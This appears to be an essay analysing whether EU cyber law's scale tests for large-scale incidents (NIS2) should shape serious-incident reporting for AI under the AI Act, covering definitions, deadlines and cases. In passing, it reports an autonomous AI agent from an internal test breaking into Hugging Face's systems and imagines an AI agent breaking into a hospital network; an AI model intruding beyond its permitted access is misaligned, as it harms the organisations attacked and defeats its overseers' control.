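# Scale and Cross-Border Reach as a Threshold for Reporting Serious AI Incidents in the EU

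## The question, and what incident reporting is for

Incident reporting means telling an authority that something has gone wrong, so that it can help, investigate or warn others. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have relied on it for decades, and the European Union has now written it into law for artificial intelligence. Any reporting scheme needs a line between the events a company must report and those it may keep to itself. Two invented cases show why that line is hard to place. In one member state, a welfare agency uses an AI system that wrongly marks thousands of families as fraudsters. The agency stops their benefits and demands money back, and some of the families lose their homes. In the other case, a shop's chatbot gives out the wrong opening hours for an afternoon in twenty member states. The first case does far more harm, although the second reaches more countries.

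Almost everyone would pick the welfare case, but under a threshold that only counted countries, the chatbot would come first. EU cybersecurity law classes an incident as "large-scale" if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two member states. EU law on AI focuses mostly on the kind of harm done. The question is whether the AI rules should adopt the two cybersecurity tests, and for what purpose.

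### The two laws and the actors

The cyber law is the NIS2 Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022). *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti, 2025) describes it as essentially a law to protect critical infrastructure, such as energy, transport, banking, healthcare, water and the core of the internet. An organisation in these sectors must report a significant incident, roughly one that causes or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage. It sends a first notice within 24 hours, a fuller one within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. These usually go to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a national team of specialists who help to contain attacks.

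The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation amended in 2026, sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavy duties on the "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, the company behind a high-risk system must report any "serious incident". This is, in short, a failure that leads to death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The number of countries affected is not part of that definition and matters only to the deadline, which drops from 15 days to two for certain cross-border breaches. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start in December 2027 for some systems and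 August 2028 for the rest.

In the welfare case, the firm that developed the system is the provider, and the agency that uses it is the deployer. If the agency identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) in the state where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

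The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and receives serious-incident reports about the most capable of them. In 2026 the European Union also gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority over some AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms. A CSIRT is involved only if the failure is also a cyber incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would report to the CSIRT under NIS2 and the agent's provider might owe a separate report to the AI Office, but neither report would necessarily contain what the other recipient needs.

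### What a report is for

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting schemes in nine safety-critical US industries and sorted their aims into learning and accountability. They found that few schemes achieve both, because people do not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The Commission's draft guidance nonetheless lists accountability among the aims of Article 73, along with early warning, timely corrective measures and public trust. Accountability does little to help decide between harm and reach as a threshold, since a company can deserve a penalty for a small local breach as well as for a large one. Three other purposes are directly relevant to that choice: responding to ongoing harm, learning from failures, and early warning.

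Reporting under NIS2 is mainly meant to support incident response. According to the preamble of the NIS 2 Directive, the first notice should let the organisation ask for assistance and should, where applicable, indicate whether the incident is likely to have a cross-border impact. Member states must also ensure that reporting does not divert staff from handling the incident. Under Article 23, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, a law firm's edition of the directive's reporting rules, the CSIRT must reply within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, on request, advice on limiting the damage. For this purpose, the most important failures to report are those where outside help can still change the outcome. Scale is a fairly good guide to those, because a state whose own responders cannot cope needs help from elsewhere, and a neighbour under the same attack needs to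 know about it.

A failure is useful for learning if it exposes a cause that somebody can fix, and the amount of damage is a poor guide to that. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Their review also cites an estimate that near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The ratio for AI is unknown, but if it is even loosely similar, a threshold that admits only the largest failures would exclude most of the evidence about why systems fail.

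A high threshold for compulsory reporting can coexist with learning, provided that people use a voluntary channel for near misses. In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, compulsory rules generally cover only severe harm, and near misses are mostly reported through voluntary channels. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to their own regulator, has collected more than two million reports since 1975. But a voluntary scheme may attract few participants. When the US railway regulator copied the aviation scheme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their technical data, would be much more willing to join.

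Early warning concerns incidents that have not happened yet. (NIS2 also calls its 24-hour notice an "early warning", but that notice concerns an incident already in progress.) The Commission wants market surveillance authorities to spot "potentially harmful patterns" at an early stage. The failures that matter most for this purpose are those likely to recur, elsewhere or in a worse form, and they are often still small when a warning would help most. If the provider of the welfare system has sold it to agencies in five other countries, the most valuable report is the one made when only a few families have been affected, before the count reaches thousands. A regulator might reasonably want to know about even a trivial error by the chatbot if it appears in twenty countries on the same afternoon, because it may mean that many services depend on one model.

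### Three versions of the proposal

Two kinds of threshold are easy to run together here. A reporting threshold is the line above which a company must tell an authority about an event. An escalation threshold is the line above which an authority that already knows of the event must alert other states or EU bodies. The company usually decides early and sees only its own part of the picture, whereas the authority decides later, possibly with several reports on its desk. The EU could bring the cyber tests into its AI rules at either point, which gives three proposals:

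- Replacement: a company reports an AI failure only if the failure exceeds one state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two states. The kind of harm no longer decides anything.
- Addition: the present harm test stays, and a failure that does not meet it becomes reportable anyway if it passes either scale test.
- Escalation: companies go on reporting by harm, and scale determines only whether the authority must alert others.

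Addition as defined here can only increase the number of reports. The EU could instead require scale as well as harm, so that a company reports only failures that are both harmful and large. This would reduce the number of reports, but it raises the same worries as replacement. The European Commission has already moved in this direction for one type of harm. Under its draft guidance, breaches of fundamental-rights law are reportable only if they significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". The guidance does not define that phrase by a number of member states, and one of its examples is simply a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The welfare case would very likely qualify as reportable under this guidance.

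Cyber law comes closest to the escalation version. Ruohonen and colleagues point out that NIS2 contains no explicit duty to report large-scale incidents. Companies have to report them because any large-scale incident must also be a significant one, and the threshold for significant incidents is much lower. Replacement would therefore use the large-scale definition as a reporting threshold, which it is not in NIS2. The definition could still work well in that role, but its presence in NIS2 is no evidence that it would.

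The case for replacement runs as follows:

1. Authorities cannot examine every AI failure.
2. The gravest failures overwhelm one state's capacity or cross borders.
3. Whoever must report can tell in time that a failure has done so.
4. Therefore, only failures that overwhelm a state or cross borders should be reportable.

The easiest premise to accept is that authorities can examine only a limited number of reports. The Commission relies on it in the draft guidance, where it says the word "serious" has a "filtering function" that spares authorities reports on which they need not act. National authorities are not over-staffed either, and the European Union gave the delay in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. However, this premise only supports having some filter, and the harm test already provides one.

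That the gravest failures are also the largest is an empirical claim, and the welfare case shows what a counterexample would look like. The claim also assumes that the gravest failures are the ones most worth hearing about, which is plausible if the purpose of reporting is response, but much less plausible if it is learning and early warning.

A recent case gives some reason to doubt that companies can see enough of an incident to judge its scale in time. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during an internal test. By late November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to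 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The companies may well have known the answers by then, but four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the regulator evidently did not have all the detail it wanted. Both scale tests require this kind of information about an incident's reach.

The other two proposals need weaker premises. Addition requires only that the harm test misses some important large failures and that companies can recognise them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) offers some support for the first premise, concluding that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Escalation shifts the judgement about scale from the company to the authority, so it can work even if companies judge scale poorly, as long as they report the underlying event. The following sections test each premise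 in turn.

### False alarms and missed cases

Any reporting threshold can produce false alarms, which are reports that no authority can use, and can miss cases that an authority needed to know about. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems in the EU fail noticeably 1,000 times in a year, and that authorities could do something useful with 50 of those failures. A rule that makes companies report all 1,000 would miss no cases but produce 950 false alarms. A rule that covers only the ten most harmful failures might produce nine useful reports and one false alarm, but miss 41 cases.

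Whether false alarms or missed cases are worse depends on what the reporting is for. During an emergency, false alarms take up responders' time when it is scarcest. For early warning, a missed case usually does more harm, because an authority can close a useless file in an hour but cannot investigate a pattern that nobody has reported to it. Officials see every false alarm, but they may not learn of a missed case until the harm becomes public. An authority that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore probably end up with too few reports.

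Vague wording can cause over-reporting and under-reporting at the same time. Ruohonen and colleagues suspect that tight deadlines and penalties will lead organisations to report "eagerly and possibly incautiously" under the new cyber laws. Companies that would rather stay quiet interpret similar rules as not requiring a report. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted stolen data from notification if it was encrypted. Companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. The phrase "exceeds a member state's capacity to respond" is much more open to interpretation than "encrypted".

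Raising or lowering the threshold on a single measure reduces one error but increases the other. Replacing harm with scale changes the measure itself, which can make both errors worse. A count of countries alone would miss the welfare case and raise a false alarm over the chatbot. The actual two-state test also requires a significant impact, so it would presumably exclude the chatbot's wrong opening hours, but it would still miss the welfare case. Only the capacity test could catch that case, and it might not, because a state that runs the faulty system itself may have all the capacity it needs to switch it off.

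## How EU cyber law separates incidents, large-scale incidents and crises

EU cyber law sorts events into levels of severity, from near misses to crises, and a large-scale incident is one of these levels. A company's duty to report starts below that level, and crisis management by ministers mostly starts above it. Four of the levels come from NIS2, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, adds one for manufacturers. The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the member states meet, added a definition of "cyber crisis" in 2025.

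### From near miss to significant incident

Under Article 6 of NIS2, a near miss is an event that could have compromised the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or digital services, but was prevented or did not materialise. For example, a hospital has a near miss if its filter blocks software that would have locked its patient files. The hospital may report this to its computer security incident response team (CSIRT) but does not have to.

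Ruohonen and colleagues find the voluntary rule sensible because monitoring tools produce a great many alerts, most of them false. They also treat near misses as false positives, which is harder to accept. A false positive is an alert raised when there is no real threat, but the attack on the hospital was real, and the next hospital's filter might not stop it.

An incident is an event that actually compromises one of the same four properties. The definition does not mention an attacker, so both a hack and a botched software update can be incidents. Reporting an ordinary incident is voluntary too. Article 30 also lets organisations outside the directive report voluntarily, but only significant incidents, threats and near misses. Criminal investigations aside, a voluntary report cannot lead to new obligations for the sender. Authorities may deal with compulsory reports first.

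Compulsory reporting starts with two categories of incident, one for products and one for services. The product category is the "severe incident" in the Cyber Resilience Act. As Ruohonen and colleagues summarise Article 14, an incident is severe if it harms or could harm a product's ability to protect data or services, or if it involves the actual or potential execution of malicious code. The manufacturer must report it to both a national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also report any vulnerability in its products that attackers are actively exploiting. Under the act, these duties apply from September 2026.

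Under Article 23 of NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, "severe operational disruption" of services or financial loss for the organisation. It is also significant if it has affected, or is capable of affecting, others through "considerable material or non-material damage". Because "capable of" covers events that have not yet done any harm, some significant incidents look much like near misses. Ruohonen and colleagues found no guidance on where the boundary between the two lies. But the Commission's 2024 implementing regulation does set numerical thresholds for damage for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital companies. For example, an incident is significant if it can cost the company more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

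The two compulsory categories can overlap. If attackers get into a power company through a flaw in its firewall, the firewall's maker may have to file one report under the Cyber Resilience Act and the power company another under NIS2. Ruohonen and colleagues note that the laws do not synchronise the two reports. Presumably the CSIRT or ENISA should pass the maker's warning on to everyone who uses the firewall, but it is unclear how that will work.

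The deadlines are nearly the same in both laws and run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after it began. Under NIS2, the 24-hour early warning can contain very little information. The 72-hour notification contains a first assessment of severity and impact, plus any technical traces of the intrusion. The final report is due one month after that notification and must describe the likely root cause and the countermeasures. If the incident is still ongoing then, the company sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month of the company handling the incident. For an actively exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer's final report is due 14 days after a fix is available.

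| Event | Who may or must report | Duty | Deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near miss | Any organisation | Voluntary | None |
| Incident | Organisations under NIS2 | Voluntary | None |
| Severe incident | Manufacturers of digital products | Mandatory | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month |
| Significant incident | Organisations under NIS2 | Mandatory | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month |
| Large-scale incident | Organisations under NIS2 | No separate duty; mandatory if also significant | As for a significant incident |

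### Companies report significance, authorities judge scale

Under Article 6(7) of NIS2, an incident is large-scale if it causes disruption "that exceeds a Member State's capacity to respond" or has "a significant impact on at least two Member States". This definition comes from a 2017 Commission recommendation, so it is older than the reporting duties in NIS2.

EU cyber law requires a company to report an incident if it is significant, whether the damage is confined to one site or reaches ten countries. "Large-scale" is not a reporting threshold, and Article 23, which contains the reporting duties, does not use the term. The company therefore does not have to decide whether the incident exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on a second state.

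The company instead describes cross-border impact in its reports, from the early warning to the final one. It must also supply any information that enables the CSIRT or other competent authority to determine that impact. The directive therefore requires the company to report a suspected impact within a day and add facts as they emerge, but leaves the conclusion to the authority.

An authority may have to alert other member states to an incident even if it is not large-scale. Under Article 23(6) of NIS2, the authority must promptly inform the other affected states and ENISA where appropriate, in particular if the incident "concerns two or more Member States". "Concerns" is a lower bar than "significant impact", the term used in the large-scale definition. If an outage paralysed a Belgian payment company at home and caused an hour of mild nuisance in Luxembourg, the effect in Luxembourg would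 not make the incident large-scale, but the Belgian authority would probably still have to tell Luxembourg about it. Anyone who wants reports of AI incidents to reach other states quickly could copy this forwarding rule without adopting the large-scale definition.

Ruohonen and colleagues argue that companies must report large-scale incidents anyway, because these count as significant. That is right for a single big failure at an organisation that NIS2 covers, but some large-scale incidents could fall outside the duty to report. The directive generally leaves out small companies and does not apply to public bodies working in defence or law enforcement, whereas the Council's guidance on cyber crises is meant to apply whatever sector or organisation is affected. An incident could also be large only when its effects are added together. If one faulty product causes minor trouble at 5,000 companies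 in twelve countries, each company may correctly conclude that its own trouble is not significant, and none would then have to report it under NIS2.

Later reforms have mostly dealt with how companies report. The Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would let companies file reports under several laws, including NIS2, through a single entry point run by ENISA. In January 2026 the Commission proposed further amendments to NIS2, mainly to ease compliance and improve data on ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until the victim pays). Neither proposal was aimed at the definition of a large-scale incident.

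### Is a large-scale incident already a crisis?

Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that the EU equates cyber crises with large-scale incidents, "albeit only implicitly". They rely on a passage in the Commission's 2025 proposal for new crisis guidance and on recital 69 of NIS2. If they are right, the two scale tests would mark the point at which an incident becomes an EU crisis, and it would be odd to use them for routine reports of any kind.

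Recital 69, by contrast, implies that a large-scale incident is not in itself a crisis. As reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital NIS2 69*, it provides that large-scale incidents "may escalate and turn into fully-fledged crises", depending on their cause and impact. In a crisis, either the EU's internal market can no longer function properly, or there are serious public security and safety risks in several member states or the whole Union. The preamble of the European Commission's proposal, *EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025), contains nearly the same wording, with "could escalate" in place of "may escalate".

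The adopted version, the Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), repeats the NIS2 definition of a large-scale incident and separately defines a cyber crisis as a large-scale incident that has escalated and has one of the effects described in recital 69. A large-scale incident is therefore not necessarily a crisis. Ministers adopted this text in June 2025, between the paper's submission in April and its revision in September, but the published paper still relies on the proposal.

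NIS2 gives some support for treating large-scale incidents and crises as a single category. None of its 41 definitions covers a crisis, and it usually mentions the two together, as "large-scale cybersecurity incidents and crises". Each member state must designate an authority to manage both and adopt one response plan for both. The distinction probably makes little difference to the official who writes that plan, but it begins to matter when someone has to decide whether to involve ministers.

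That decision falls under a different text, *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018), which sets the rules for the Integrated Political Crisis Response, the EU's arrangement for coordinating governments in all kinds of emergencies. The presidency first activated the arrangement in October 2015, over the refugee and migration crisis. The 2018 text defines a crisis as a situation of such "wide-ranging impact or political significance" that it requires timely coordination and response at the EU's political level. The definition doesn't specify a number of affected states or a measure of capacity.

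Because of the word "or" in that definition, an incident can be a crisis under the 2018 decision without being large-scale. Suppose hackers falsify the results on one member state's official election website for an hour on election night. If the state repairs the site by itself and no other country suffers any disruption, the incident probably fails both scale tests, but ministers could still call it a crisis because of its political significance. A large-scale incident also need not be a crisis. A software fault that stops card payments in two countries for an afternoon passes the two-state test if the impact is significant, but hardly anyone would convene ministers over it. Under the 2025 blueprint, an incident must be large-scale to count as a cyber crisis.

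### What the label sets in motion

EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, is the main body for large-scale incidents. Its members are the national authorities that manage cyber crises, and ENISA provides the secretariat. The network acts as an intermediary between the technicians in the CSIRTs and the politicians in the Council. Under Article 16 of NIS2, it develops a shared understanding of large-scale incidents, assesses their consequences, proposes ways to limit the damage, coordinates their management and supports political decisions.

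The label's one direct legal effect here is to change the Commission's role in EU-CyCLONe. The Commission normally attends as an observer, but it becomes a member when a "potential or ongoing" large-scale incident has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on services that NIS2 covers. Because potential incidents count, the network does not have to wait for proof that either test is met.

In the blueprint, the Council of the European Union describes how an incident should be escalated. The national CSIRTs, which have their own network, should advise EU-CyCLONe on whether an incident may be large-scale. Each network then decides for itself whether to activate. The blueprint is a non-binding recommendation, and it only "encourages" states to share news of a significant incident within the networks.

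The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of emergency response services set up under the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, exists to help states whose own responders are not enough. According to the blueprint, help should arrive within 24 hours of a request. Ruohonen and colleagues report that states may request it for significant incidents as well as large-scale ones, so nobody has to apply the capacity test and establish that a country's own capacity is exhausted before help can come. Some countries outside the EU can use the reserve too. The act also lets ENISA and the CSIRTs review significant and large-scale incidents afterwards to draw lessons from them.

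The Council's presidency, which rotates among the member states every six months, separately decides whether to activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response. Any member state may invite it to do so. The presidency normally consults the affected states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief before deciding. The Council of the European Union's 2018 decision sets out two modes: an information-sharing mode, used to establish what is happening, and a full mode, in which officials prepare response measures for ministers. If a state has invoked the solidarity clause in the EU treaties, a formal call for help from the others, the presidency must activate the full mode immediately.

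The label therefore has fewer legal effects than its name suggests. It triggers EU-CyCLONe's main role and gives the Commission a full seat there, but the reserve can be used without it, and it does not oblige the presidency to act, so a mistaken classification has fairly minor legal consequences. If the EU used the same definition as a reporting threshold for AI, a mistake could mean that a company breaks the law or that an authority never hears of the failure.

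### Doubts about how it would work

Ruohonen and colleagues are not convinced that the coordination process will work well. An incident needs technical analysis before politicians can decide anything, and the documents name many bodies that might take part: the Commission, ENISA, the diplomatic service, both networks, the police agency Europol, the EU institutions' own response team and the EU's intelligence and satellite bodies. Ruohonen and colleagues could not establish who does the analysis, or what the consequences of a false alarm would be. Preparations and meetings come before coordination, which could cause harmful delays in a fast attack. The paper also cites a Commission assessment from 2020, before NIS2, which found that states shared information ad hoc and left cross-border spillovers out of their risk analyses.

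The adopted blueprint partly answers this by giving the CSIRTs network the job of advising on whether an incident is large-scale. It also calls on EU-CyCLONe to agree on a common severity scale within 24 months, by June 2027. The scale should take account of the impact on services, the number and importance of the affected organisations, knock-on effects, and monetary, reputational and political damage, but the list does not include the number of countries affected. Until the scale exists, two states can reasonably disagree about whether the same outage has a "significant" impact.

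A hypothetical case in the paper shows how hard the classification could be. A manufacturer tells a Nordic CSIRT and ENISA that attackers in Southeast Asia are exploiting a flaw in its industrial control systems. A week later, two water companies in southern Europe report near misses, which their CSIRT dismisses as noise and does not pass on. After another week, two regions of a second Nordic country lose power, and Lithuania reports a similar failure. Power returns within about eight hours.

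EU-CyCLONe then advises against activating the EU's crisis framework, even though the preliminary investigation shows the incident meets the large-scale definition. About a month after the manufacturer's first report, investigators find that attackers struck the grid in only one country. Lithuania lost power because it shares that grid, and the near misses at the water companies involved the same flaw.

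The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen, but it clarifies the rules. The two-state test depends on where the impact falls, so an attack in one country can meet it if the effects spread through a shared network. The most useful early clue came from near misses that nobody had to report, which is a good reason not to dismiss near misses as false positives. The scenario also undercuts the paper's equation of large-scale incidents with crises, because officials in it find that an incident is large-scale but sensibly decline to treat it as an EU crisis.

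### The Danish energy attacks and the CrowdStrike outage

In May 2023, attackers broke into more than twenty Danish energy companies through a flaw in a firewall product. The companies had not installed an already available update that fixed the flaw. SektorCERT, a non-profit response team run by Danish infrastructure companies, investigated the attacks, and Denmark's national cyber authority raised the threat level for the energy sector to "very high".

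Ruohonen and colleagues judge that this was not a crisis in the EU's sense, and it does not seem to have been a large-scale incident either. All the companies they describe were Danish, which suggests that the attacks did not meet the two-state test. The capacity test is a matter of judgement, but they report no sign that the attacks overwhelmed Denmark's responders. The number of victims does not settle the classification by itself, because an attack on two companies in different countries can qualify when an attack on twenty in one country does not. Under today's rules, many of the Danish companies would still have had to report, because an intruder inside an energy company's network can cause severe disruption. A reporting rule based on the large-scale definition would probably have left the authorities without those reports.

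On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, including in several EU countries. The outage counts as an incident under NIS2, even though no attacker was involved, because the update made services unavailable.

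The two-state test is easy to apply here, and the outage almost certainly meets it. The capacity test is much less clear. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines one by one. The affected organisations did most of that work, so it is hard to say what a member state's "capacity to respond" would refer to. Since meeting one test is enough, the outage was large-scale on the wording of Article 6(7). It was probably not a cyber crisis under the 2025 blueprint, because most services recovered within days and the internal market kept functioning.

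This fits badly with a remark by Ruohonen and colleagues that there are no publicly disclosed cases of a large-scale incident under NIS2, and that such an incident has "supposedly" not yet happened in Europe. The remark is defensible in a narrow sense, because member states had until October 2024, three months after the outage, to put NIS2 into national law, so no company could have owed a report about it under the new rules. But Ruohonen and colleagues may also have defined large-scale incidents too strictly. If large-scale incidents are the same thing as crises, an outage that never became a crisis is not counted, although it does count under the definitions the Council adopted.

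The lack of disclosed cases is weak evidence that no large-scale incidents have occurred. NIS2 does not require anyone to announce that an incident was large-scale. The quarterly summaries that member states send to ENISA contain anonymised and aggregated data, and a CSIRT may inform the public about an incident but does not have to. Large-scale incidents could therefore occur and be handled without outsiders learning how officials had classified them. This is a practical problem for anyone thinking of moving the definition into AI law, because there are no published decisions to show companies what "exceeds a Member State's capacity" means.

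## What counts as a serious incident for high-risk AI systems

Under the AI Act, harm to one person in one country can be enough to make a failure reportable. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that results, directly or indirectly, in one of four harms:

- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation;
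- (c) someone infringes obligations under EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Much of this wording is vague, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad criticism from companies that must build reporting procedures around it. The act required the European Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft almost eight weeks late, with the notice *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025), which invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The draft is therefore still the best evidence of how the Commission reads the definition, although it is not binding and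 several of its lists end in a bracketed gap.

### The failure has to lead to harm

The AI Act does not define "incident" on its own. In its draft guidance, the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or to meet the performance level stated in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission advises against a strict distinction between the two and gives one list of examples for both: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

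These descriptions don't easily cover systems that do harm by working as designed. Suppose the welfare agency had ordered a system that treats foreign names as a sign of fraud, and it did. Under a literal reading of the descriptions, there was no deviation and no malfunction. The Commission probably doesn't want that result, because its examples of reportable cases include a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. But the draft doesn't explicitly say that a harmful design counts.

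A misclassification becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms. If an AI system ranks a heart-attack patient as low risk and a nurse corrects the ranking in time, the provider has nothing to report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions the Commission tries to follow, would call this an "AI hazard". NIS2 is stricter, since an incident that is merely "capable of" causing severe disruption can be significant. The exclusion of near misses is probably the biggest weakness in the AI Act's definition for learning and early warning. A scale test would not make them reportable, because a near miss has not yet had an impact in any state.

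The words "directly or indirectly" cover cases where a human decision comes between the system and the harm. The draft's test is whether the harm would, or probably would, have happened in the same form without the failure. The causal link remains when a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because software misread a scan, or when an employer considers only the applicants that a biased CV filter let through.

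The Commission counts a harm only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, a limit that Article 3(49) does not contain. A caseworker who stops a family's benefits because of a false fraud score is using the system as intended. If an official used the same score to decide which parents should lose custody of their children, the provider could argue that nobody foresaw that use. The limit makes sense for assigning blame but less sense for early warning, since regulators may particularly want to hear about surprising uses.

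### How serious the harm must be

The draft sets a low threshold for serious harm to health, taken from guidance on medical devices. Such harm includes life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, serious psychological disease, and any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. One patient's extra night in hospital because of an AI system could meet this threshold.

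The bar for critical infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious. Seriousness alone would be easy to show, since the draft's examples include "disruption in social and economic activities", a fair description of most long power cuts. For irreversibility, the European Commission looks at whether:

- someone must rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available;
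- water, soil or air is contaminated;
- essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are lost beyond reliable recovery;
- a critical point such as a power substation is out of action for good, and a replacement would take years;
- a satellite is lost and cannot be replaced without a long procedure.

If an AI system that balances an electricity grid failed and blacked out two countries for three days, the blackout would almost certainly be a large-scale incident in cyber law. But if the power came back and the equipment was undamaged, it would not be a serious incident under Article 3(49)(b), because the disruption was reversible. The CrowdStrike outage would have failed the same test if an AI system had caused it, since technicians could repair the machines. The blackout might still qualify under another heading, for instance if a patient on a home ventilator died, but then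 the report would depend on the death and not on the millions of people without power.

Cases like this are the best argument for the addition proposal, in which scale makes a failure reportable even if it does not meet the harm test. The argument is limited, though, because the state would already learn of the blackout from the grid operator, which would have to report it under NIS2. The authority that supervises AI might still not receive a report from the company that built the AI system.

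Under the draft, the seriousness of property damage depends on whether the property can still be used for its intended purpose, with a minimum threshold of 5% of the purchase price. Because the threshold is a percentage, €4 million of damage to a €100 million factory falls below it, while €100 of damage to a €1,000 wheelchair exceeds it. The draft also lists cultural significance, people's livelihoods, permanence and effects on the surrounding area, but does not explain how these factors combine with the threshold. For environmental damage, it uses factors from EU environmental crime law: the area's prior condition and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage.

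Scale already plays a small part in judging whether an incident is serious. A footnote in the draft advises that seriousness should generally reflect "the scale and scope of the harm", as well as its monetary value. A large number of victims can therefore make a borderline case serious, but nothing suggests that a death or hospital stay is excluded because only one person was affected.

### Why "on a large scale" is contestable

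The European Commission makes scale a condition only for fundamental rights incidents, which must involve a significant interference "on a large scale" with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These incidents fall under point (c) of the definition, which, unlike points (a), (b) and (d), does not include the word "serious". Because Article 73 is about serious incidents, the Commission argues that point (c) needs a narrow reading.

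This argument is close to circular because it uses the label "serious incident" to narrow the Article 3(49) definition that gives the label its meaning. The legislators may also have left out the word "serious" on purpose, because they considered any breach of fundamental-rights law serious. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the draft quotes, does include the word, in the phrase "a serious violation of human rights". But it does not require a large scale, so one grave violation would satisfy it.

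Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches a man to a suspect, and the police hold him for a month. If the police breached EU rights law, the act's wording would probably make this a serious incident. The draft would exclude it because the loss of liberty, though grave, affects only one person. The draft's nearest example is a biometric system that "frequently" misidentifies people of certain backgrounds, but a regulator that waits for frequent errors misses the early warning a single case could give.

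The Commission's wish to filter out minor cases is reasonable, since one credit-scoring system can produce thousands of doubtful refusals a year. But its wording requires an infringement to be both significant and large-scale. If either a grave interference or a large number of victims were enough, the rule would still exclude trivial cases but would cover the detention of a single person.

### From discovery to report

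Reporting under Article 73 usually involves two organisations, because the deployer, which uses the system, tends to see the harm before the provider does. Once the deployer has told the provider, the provider must report to the national authorities in the "Member States where that incident occurred". Under the draft, the deployer would take over the provider's duties if the provider did not answer within 24 hours.

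The plural "Member States" means that a provider whose system fails in six countries should report in all six. If the provider does not know where the incident happened, however, the draft uses the deployer's place of business instead. So if an Austrian firm's recruitment tool rejects applicants from across the EU and the provider can't tell where they live, Austria may be the only country to receive a report.

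The provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Each type of incident also has a final deadline, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
| --- | --- |
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
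| Any serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

When someone dies, a suspected causal link between the AI system and the death is enough to trigger the duty to report. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The Commission recommends this when nobody can tell within two days whether an infrastructure disruption is irreversible. Most of these deadlines are much longer than the 24-hour limit in NIS2. A report that arrives after two weeks will seldom help contain the damage, so the AI deadlines suit investigation better than emergency response.

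The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the AI Act, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The draft counts software updates, overwritten training data and edited log files among such alterations, so a provider must notify the authorities before applying even an urgent patch. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority informs the national bodies that enforce those rights.

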